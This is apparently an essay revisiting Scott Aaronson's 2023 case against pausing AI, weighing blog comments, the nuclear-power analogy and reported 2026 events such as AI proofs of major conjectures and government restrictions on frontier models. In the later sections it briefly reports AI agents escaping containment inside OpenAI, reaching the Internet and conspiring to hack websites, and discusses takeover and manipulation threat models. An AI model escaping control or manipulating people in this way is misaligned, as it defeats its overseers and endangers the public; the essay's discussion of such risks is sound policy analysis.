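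Adam Treat (#85), who had developed chess programs, offered the reassurance that chess was more popular than ever, even though an ordinary program could now beat the best player in history a thousand games to nil. Araújo answered that chess had once been a serious intellectual pursuit and was now just a game. Aaronson (#103) replied that if people knew an AI could answer their questions and refused to switch it on, science would become exactly that kind of game, with the solutions printed at the back of the book. Araújo (#120) countered that building the AI, unlike looking up a solution, would change the world irreversibly. That is a fair point, but it concerns the AI's other effects rather than the value of its answers.

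SR quoted the statistician David Blackwell, who said he had never been interested in doing research, only in understanding, and that he often had to work things out himself because nobody else had. A machine can take away the satisfaction of being first, but mathematicians like Blackwell would still have plenty to do, because it can't understand things for them.

These arguments were hypothetical until 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation method is intractably hard. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her, and that their nine-year-old son taunted her that a robot had solved the problem of her whole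 career.

Moshkovitz couldn't read the paper without help from an AI, and one of its central constructions struck her as "alien craziness". Aaronson guessed that she was feeling every emotion at once, including vindication, because many colleagues had doubted that the conjecture was true. This is the loss Araújo described. But she was already analyzing the proof, suspected that a more natural one existed, and could imagine a mathematics that would be heavenly for people with creative ideas. Her enthusiasm doesn't rebut Araújo's practical prediction that funders who want results will buy them from AIs.

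### Too weak to prove, too weak to kill

In 2023 Aaronson took some comfort from the limits of language models. Tim McCormack (#19) saw no reason to believe that a language model could ever prove the Riemann hypothesis, because it could only produce variations on what people had already said. Aaronson (#68) agreed that a proof would take a qualitative leap. But he said that a model too weak to prove the hypothesis also seemed too weak to invent nanotechnology that instantly wipes out humanity, as in the alignment camp's scenario, so people could relax about that scenario while the hypothesis remained unproved.

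An unproved theorem is a sign of safety only if mathematical ability comes before every ability that could be fatal. Commenter #65 doubted that it does, saying that talking to ChatGPT felt like interviewing a candidate who was bluffing, and that a skilled con artist can do enormous damage without advancing science. Treat (#58) worried that nobody would notice when a machine became superhumanly persuasive. People can see that a chess program is superhuman when it wins, but people under expert manipulation may believe they are making up their own minds. A manipulator would still need human helpers and time to cause a catastrophe, so the objection doesn't refute Aaronson's point about instant nanotechnology, but it does show that an unproved theorem does not protect against slower disasters.

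On 20 November 2026, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised form of the Riemann Hypothesis. In the version Aaronson considers easiest to understand, the hypothesis is that the number of primes between 1 and n is very close to what it would be if every integer x above 1 had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, with an error that never grows much faster than √n. An earlier AI proof had established a weaker version with most of the same consequences for number theory.

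The new proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In 2023, Marty Plotkin (#194) had asked how an LLM would determine whether its proof was valid, and whether it would need another component to check it. Lean provides that check. Aaronson noted that several AI results had needed retraction, but so far none with a Lean certificate.

More results followed within the week. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes a dinner at which he and his guests waited with their phones out for the next upload. OpenAI and Anthropic had proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P≠NP. Then OpenAI settled how fast a computer can multiply two n × n matrices, showing that the number of steps must grow roughly as n^(9/4). Aaronson had never expected a lower bound of that kind to be much easier than P≠NP, and he now felt "in my bones" that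 a proof of P≠NP was not far off.

Aaronson took comfort in 2023 from the argument that without the proof there could be no instant apocalypse. Now there is a proof, so that comfort is gone. This doesn't mean the apocalypse is near, because proving theorems was at most one of the abilities a world-destroying AI would need. Mathematics also suits these systems unusually well, because a model can use Lean to check at once whether an argument works, and a million failures harm nobody. Designing a weapon takes physical experiments, which are slow and which other people may notice. This is Aaronson's older argument about trial and error, made in reply to the fear of a hard takeoff, and his case against an instant apocalypse now depends on it alone.

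Some theorems are dangerous in themselves. Aaronson expects some of the new algorithms to break cryptosystems now in use, and he is "virtually certain" that the AI companies already have at least one such result, though he doesn't know exactly what it is. He also thought the week felt like the start of a singularity, a runaway acceleration of progress, and hoped it would "merely" be a singularity for hard mathematics.

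Humanity now has one of the answers Aaronson named in 2023 and is still here. That doesn't prove the gamble was wise, any more than surviving a round of Russian roulette does. People also don't have the full benefit of the answer yet. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. For now, they have the kind of truth he told Davis he would try to welcome.

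Other questions on his list may not be answerable the same way. Dimitris Papadimitriou (#111) had argued that no amount of thinking could find the right theory of quantum gravity without observations to test it, though he added that mathematicians perhaps had more reason to worry. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't justify any further risk, because people will keep it whether or not anyone builds a stronger model. Only answers that are still missing could justify that risk. A reader of the November post who signed as Mediocre Joe (#5) wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was cool, but "it ain't going to pay the bills". His own list started with cures for a few diseases and a workable fusion reactor.

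## Ban, restrict or release

Anyone who rejects Aaronson's gamble still has to say how to stop it, and Aaronson thought that stopping it would itself do damage. He admitted that societies heavily restrict some peaceful technologies that many people want, such as human genetic enhancement, prediction markets and mind-altering drugs, but suggested that the merits of each restriction were arguable at best. He wrote that restricting a technology requires either government force, as in the War on Drugs with its "gigantic surveillance and incarceration regime", or enough people to keep up the firings, boycotts, denunciation and shame.

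Drugs are a poor model for LLMs, at least as of February 2023, because people can grow cannabis at home, while only a few companies could train a model like ChatGPT. Commenter #12, who opposed a ban, thought that somebody might in theory build a dangerous AI in a garage, but that chipmaking was complex and centralised enough for governments to control. The commenter worried more that ordinary people might lose access to powerful computers as a side effect. A ban would still require force, but mostly against factories and data centres rather than millions of users.

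The essay also mentions a restriction that Aaronson didn't regret, the one on nuclear explosives. He wrote that they could have deflected asteroids or redirected rivers, and that nobody has used them that way, mostly because civilization decided in the 1960s not to make their use normal, though the Soviet Union did set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, some of them to dig a canal. Aaronson brought up nuclear weapons only to say that GPT wasn't one. But the example weakens his general claim that restricting technology is a "dangerous business", because he thought this restriction was worth having.

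He also asked by what right anyone could take generative AI away now that the world had "tasted the forbidden fruit". People would certainly lose something if it were withdrawn. Steve E, in comment #1 on Aaronson's March 2023 post about a pause, said GPT-4 made him ten times more productive and that he didn't want to give up a definite benefit to avoid a possible risk. As a general principle, though, Aaronson's argument would encourage companies to rush, because they could protect a product from challenge by launching it before anybody had time to object.

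### The lesson of nuclear power

Aaronson's main evidence that opposition to technology can backfire is the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, an example he says he thinks about constantly. The activists felt sure they were saving the world from meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. In his telling, they tied the industry up in bureaucracy and drove up its costs, on the principle that a plant cheap enough to compete couldn't be safe enough, and the world burned more fossil fuel as a result.

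He is only partly right about the costs. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues studied five decades of American plant costs and attributed more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of labour. Containment buildings more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulations explained only part of that. But regulation can also raise soft costs, since a late rule change keeps supervisors on site for longer, so the activists may still be partly to blame. The timing is stronger evidence in their favour. American utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Orders were already dwindling before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and borrowing became expensive.

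The claim about fossil fuels has better support. Germany began closing its reactors early after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha calculated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019) that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They put the social cost at about 12 billion dollars a year, more than 70 per cent of it from the higher risk of death from air pollution.

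AHD (#20) objected that Aaronson assumed things would have gone well if nobody had held nuclear power back. The German figures partly answer this, but they cover reactors that were already running, so they can't show what would have happened if countries had built hundreds more in the 1970s under looser rules. Simon (#11) thought the first activists were right to challenge companies and governments that neglected public safety, and that they helped bring in the rules that made responsible use possible. In Simon's view, the harm came later, when the movement kept rejecting the technology. If Simon is right, the lesson for AI is to regulate early and to recognize when the rules are good enough.

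Commenter #3 guessed that most activists had expected fossil fuels to run out soon, and so couldn't have foreseen the consequences. That excuses them, but it also supports Aaronson's point that sincere people can badly misjudge what they are preventing.

Aaronson added that perhaps global warming will turn out to be the only thing holding off another ice age, in which case the anti-nuclear activists saved civilization after all. He gave this as a reason for not accepting anyone's detailed scenario for AI, utopian or dystopian. But the caveat also weakens his analogy. If people can't foresee the effects of blocking a technology, they can't foresee the effects of releasing it either, and someone who reasoned from leaded petrol instead of nuclear power would draw the opposite lesson. A mistaken ban is also easier to correct than a mistaken release. A country that wrongly rejected reactors can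 still build them, even though the carbon stays in the air, whereas nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Between stop and go

Several readers wanted something short of a ban. Commenter #31 wrote that the decision "shouldn't be 'stop or go'" and that developers should pause, put all their resources into a credible plan for alignment, and then continue within its limits, or stop for good if no failsafe was possible. Tim McCormack (#19) said a general ban on LLMs was unnecessary because OpenAI could license them much more restrictively. He thought this would work as a stopgap, since the models were too large for the public to train or run. AHD wanted careful testing before a wider release, instead of "everyone, everywhere, all at once".

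The last two options don't need police or boycotts. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months. Alexis Hunt (#25) said that Hunt's group at Google persuaded the company to limit its image-identification products, against its business interests, because customers might misuse them. The case against prohibition doesn't apply to decisions like these. Competition is a more serious obstacle, because a cautious company can lose customers to a careless one, as OpenAI feared it would if it used Aaronson's watermark.

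A slower release also makes sense for harms that depend on speed. Commenter #35 was happy for AI to take every job eventually and thought a slow takeover could create a utopia, but thought 50 per cent unemployment within a decade would wreck civilization. Aaronson (#29) also expected a huge effect on jobs. He wondered whether people would adapt, as they had when coachmen and typists lost their work, or whether no intellectual tasks would be left for them. Waiting to find out is much safer if the change is gradual.

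McCormack's stopgap didn't last long, because licensing can control a company's own product but not a rival model that anybody can copy. By the end of March, Adam Treat (#9 on the pause post) was describing a surge of people running powerful models on ordinary hardware, after somebody leaked the weights of Meta's Llama model. Treat wanted OpenAI to publish its alignment data and techniques so that people running their own models could make them safer.

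### Learning by releasing

OpenAI made its own case for release in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a policy statement about artificial general intelligence (AI systems generally smarter than humans). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, published the statement on 24 February 2023, two days after Aaronson's essay. Altman defended iterative deployment, in which a company releases successive models so that society and developers can learn from each. He argued that if a company worked in secret until it had something extremely powerful, the world would have only one chance to get it right. A series of weaker models would give people time to discover the benefits and drawbacks, and governments time to make rules. He added that the balance between the benefits and drawbacks of release could shift, in which case OpenAI would change its plans.

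This is a stronger case for release than Aaronson's because it presents release as a way to make AI safer, while Aaronson mostly argued that ChatGPT was fascinating and had done little harm. It also depends on more, since it works only if people learn from one model before the next arrives.

On 1 March, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, criticised Altman's statement. He imagined ExxonMobil publishing a statement praising environmentalists and promising to do everything they wanted once climate change became a real threat. An environmentalist might be grateful and still notice that the company was going to keep drilling. Alexander also blamed OpenAI for helping to start the race that made caution difficult, but he still thought its promises were worth having.

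### Six months

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to step in if they refused. The letter quoted Altman's remark that independent review might "at some point" be important before a company trained a new system, and said that point had come. It didn't ask anybody to withdraw ChatGPT or GPT-4, so Aaronson's argument about taking the fruit away didn't apply to it.

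Aaronson answered on 30 March. He found the call for extreme caution "far from absurd" and accepted that advanced AI might eventually need the same sorts of safeguards as nuclear weapons. But he asked the signers whether their reasoning would also have stopped the printing press, why they had chosen six months, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. A fourth question repeated his charge that people who mocked GPT and also feared it were inconsistent, and the insults he listed included "piffle", the word used by Ernest Davis, who had signed.

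Hunt (#5) answered all four. Hunt wrote that the reasoning did apply to any technology, but only to risks that people could already identify, because nobody can wait for every unknown to disappear. Hunt preferred a pause of eighteen months, long enough for a government to write rules and short enough to make it hurry. Development could resume once those rules covered the identified risks. Hunt would not have regulated scaling itself. Hunt argued that if governments enforced demanding standards for fair hiring, for example, companies selling AI hiring tools would become interested in how their systems worked.

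The best argument for a pause came from a friend of Aaronson's in academic AI who had long doubted predictions of doom. The friend told him that researchers had started writing papers on the safety of ChatGPT, only for GPT-4 to make them obsolete a few months later. Aaronson joked that a six-month pause would be just long enough to get papers into conferences, but his friend had described a failure of iterative deployment. If outside researchers can't finish studying one model before its successor arrives, they learn much less from its release than Altman promised.

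Aaronson also said he couldn't see why a story in which GPT-5 kills everyone was a thousand or a million times more likely than one in which it helps save the world. Pat (#4) pointed out that even 50/50 odds would be enough to make the case for a shutdown. Aaronson's own limit, his Faust parameter, was far lower, at 0.02.

The practical objections in the comments were stronger. CB (#2) said that a pause in the United States would just give China a six-month lead. Henry Kautz (#7) expected a government moratorium to outlast its deadline, spread beyond LLMs and deprive AI research of years of funding. Treat (#8) imagined congressional hearings turning into a partisan circus. A pause helps only if somebody uses it well, and these readers doubted that anybody would. Yudkowsky, writing in *TIME*, wanted to halt AI scaling, by military strikes on data centres if necessary, until researchers had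 solved the alignment problem. Aaronson called this position consistent, though his worry about the force behind a ban applies to it more than to any other proposal.

Two days later, on 1 April, Aaronson admitted in *Quips are what I've got* that he had no "belief system at all" for deciding questions such as whether to pause AI. When people he respected held opposite views, he could switch between them as if looking at an optical illusion. He added that anyone who disliked the post could treat it as an April Fool. Staying undecided had a practical effect, however, because companies kept training new models in the meantime. Tyson (#16), who admired his humility, warned that people can't easily pause something they depend on, and that doing so later could be like cutting off the electricity. Tyson thought the spring of 2023 might be the last comfortable moment for a break. Aaronson had treated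 people's attachment to AI as a reason not to take it away, but it is also a reason to think hard before they become attached.

### Restriction in 2026

Companies and governments have since tried some of the options between a ban and full release. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Duncan Sabien write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) that by March 2026 Anthropic had "stumbled upon nation-state-level hacking ability" in its Mythos model. Anthropic gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview, and in April it announced Project Glasswing, an attempt to head off a cybersecurity crisis. This is close to what McCormack had suggested, and no government forced Anthropic to do it.

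Parekh (2026) writes in *'All Together Now' in AI* that in June the US government forced Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. That period is too short to show whether a lasting ban would work, but it suggests that a government can withdraw a commercial model without anything like a war on drugs. The EU has a more orderly procedure that uses the ordinary tools of product regulation. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

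None of this applies to open-weight models. The best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by some months. If that gap holds, a government that withdraws a leading public model delays public access to something comparable by only those months. The value of restriction therefore depends on what people do with that time. A few months may be enough to repair some vulnerable software, but most legislation takes far longer. A longer delay would require restricting the companies that train open models as well, perhaps by controlling chips, as commenter #12 foresaw.

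Rules about release also come too late for some dangers. Yudkowsky and his co-authors write that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and quickly reached the Internet. A company can refuse to sell a model and still lose control of it, so by the autumn people were arguing about how fast companies should develop AI at all.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, although Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already disagreed. Bryant (2026), in *A.I. policy paralysis at a time of A.I. panic*, quotes Altman telling the UN Security Council that it didn't matter whether people put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, because "None of these levels are remotely acceptable." The lower figure is a twentieth of Aaronson's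 Faust parameter. But Alexander's ExxonMobil comparison applies until the companies actually slow down.

Slowing down is also a milder step than a pause, which Amodei calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race, they would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind.

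Replying to Alexander's argument against unilateral pauses, Irving (2026) defends a plan in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that one company could start alone. The company would stop training more capable models, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if others didn't follow. Irving concedes that such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. Still, both plans deal with two of Aaronson's questions from 2023, how long to pause and when to resume, by setting a condition instead of a date.

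### Aaronson after the warning signs

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, published on 15 September, Aaronson (2026) recalled that he and other sceptics used to say that if AI was ever going to take over the world, there would be warning signs first. The time to panic would be when, for example, AI agents escaped from containment and conspired to hack websites, and AIs solved major mathematical problems. Aaronson wrote that both had now happened, and claimed only to hold the conservative position of 2006, updated for the facts, which he expressed as a scream of nearly three lines of the capital letter A.

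He had lost patience with people who wait for AI to do something dramatic and then decide that it doesn't count. He wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge civilization would face in their lifetimes, and that he himself had been wrong. He felt this in the pit of his stomach when he put his children to bed, and he no longer knew what careers to suggest to his graduate students.

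In 2023 Aaronson had wanted to hold off "until we learn more", and he said he had since learned a great deal. But a scream leaves open whether governments should license models, restrict them or halt their training. He had called for more caution from governments in 2025, and in the September post he wrote that the future would depend on how well people directed AI's power "toward human flourishing". He didn't choose between Amodei's slowdown and Lifland's pause in either statement.

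In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, written on 24 November after another week of mathematical breakthroughs, Aaronson (2026) still didn't choose between banning, restricting and releasing the models. He wrote that he hardly drinks, but that he would raise a glass that night and pray that he and his children would be glad to live in the world "at the bottom of this terrifying rollercoaster".
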